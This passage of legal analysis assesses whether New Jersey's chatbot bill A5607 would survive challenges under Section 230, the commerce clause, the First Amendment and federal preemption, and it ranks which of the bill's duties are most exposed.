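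New Jersey has a helpful precedent in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where the Third Circuit ruled that TikTok's recommendations to a child were the company's own expression. Section 230 therefore did not protect them, even though other people had made the videos. A chatbot company should arguably get no more protection than TikTok did, because its own software writes the words.

The ruling also makes it harder for companies to combine Section 230 and First Amendment defenses. They would argue under Section 230 that a chatbot's words came from someone else, but would probably have to call the words their own to claim First Amendment protection. They could fall back on users' right to receive information, but even then the two defenses would be hard to reconcile.

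The furniture store in Red Bank might have a better Section 230 defense than its vendor. If the store only installed the chatbot, it could argue that another company provided the output, which could block some injury claims against the store even though A5607 would make it liable. The defense would be weaker if the store had written the chatbot's instructions or supplied the false information that caused the injury. Section 230 would provide little defense against the data limits, since selling a chat log has nothing to do with publishing someone else's words.

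### Can New Jersey regulate a company in California?

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long read it as limiting state laws that interfere with that trade. A chatbot company in San Francisco might argue that New Jersey was controlling how the company designs and tests a product used across the country. The geographic uncertainty raised at the committee hearing would help that argument.

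The main recent decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), favors New Jersey. The Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court held that a state law can have large effects elsewhere as long as it doesn't favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. A challenger can still argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits, but such claims rarely succeed.

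A5607 would treat a company in Newark and a company in San Francisco alike. If the San Francisco company had 40 users in New Jersey, the state could probably require it to stop selling those users' chats. The monthly assessment is a closer case because the company would have to do the same testing for 40 users as for 4 million. It could limit its costs by blocking users in New Jersey, but a court might ask whether the benefit to 40 people justified making the company choose between testing and leaving the state. Exempting companies with few New Jersey users would answer most of this objection.

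New Jersey would have a much weaker legal case if it penalized the company for selling the chats of someone who had never left Ohio, which is another reason to limit the bill to people in New Jersey.

Business witnesses have also warned New Jersey lawmakers about a patchwork of state rules, Seewald reports in coverage of other AI bills. That is a good policy argument for a national standard, but it doesn't by itself make a state law unconstitutional, because states often have different rules for the same product.

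### Could the federal government override the bill?

Congress can override state law, but an executive order alone cannot. Congress does not appear to have passed a general ban on state chatbot laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. California and New York enacted new chatbot laws in the fall of 2026, and Giella mentions no federal obstacle in her November account of the steps A5607 would have to go through.

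In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. Under the order, states with AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. In April 2026 the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. That law is very different from A5607, but the suit showed that the administration was willing to go to court.

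The order told officials not to propose that Congress override state child-safety laws, but it did not bar the task force from challenging those laws. The order had no similar exemption for consumer protection. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers.

A5607 would fit poorly into either exemption because it protects adults as well as children and applies specifically to chatbots, rather than being a general consumer law. If Congress adopted that approach, New Jersey might keep its rule on children's data but lose the monthly assessment for adults. The state could still use its existing Consumer Fraud Act against a company that lied about its chatbot. Much would depend on the final wording, and Congress could instead set minimum standards and let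 states go further.

### Which duties are most exposed?

The duty to reduce risks is the most vulnerable to legal challenge if the Attorney General uses it to control what chatbots say to adults. Such rules would restrict output directly, and the bill gives little guidance about which harms justify them. The duty to publish assessments is the next most vulnerable, because the Ninth Circuit has already blocked two kinds of required reports. The Attorney General could make both duties much easier to defend in court by choosing narrow, countable behaviors.

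The advertising rule and the parental consent requirement are also at risk, mainly because they could stop people from getting lawful content they want. A court probably would not block the strict liability provision before anyone sued under it, but free-speech defenses could defeat individual claims, particularly those based on a chatbot's advice or opinions.

The duties most likely to survive a legal challenge are protecting chat logs with reasonable security and letting users download them. Neither limits what a company or its chatbot may say, and a company could comply for New Jersey users without changing its product elsewhere. The ban on selling chats is almost as likely to survive.
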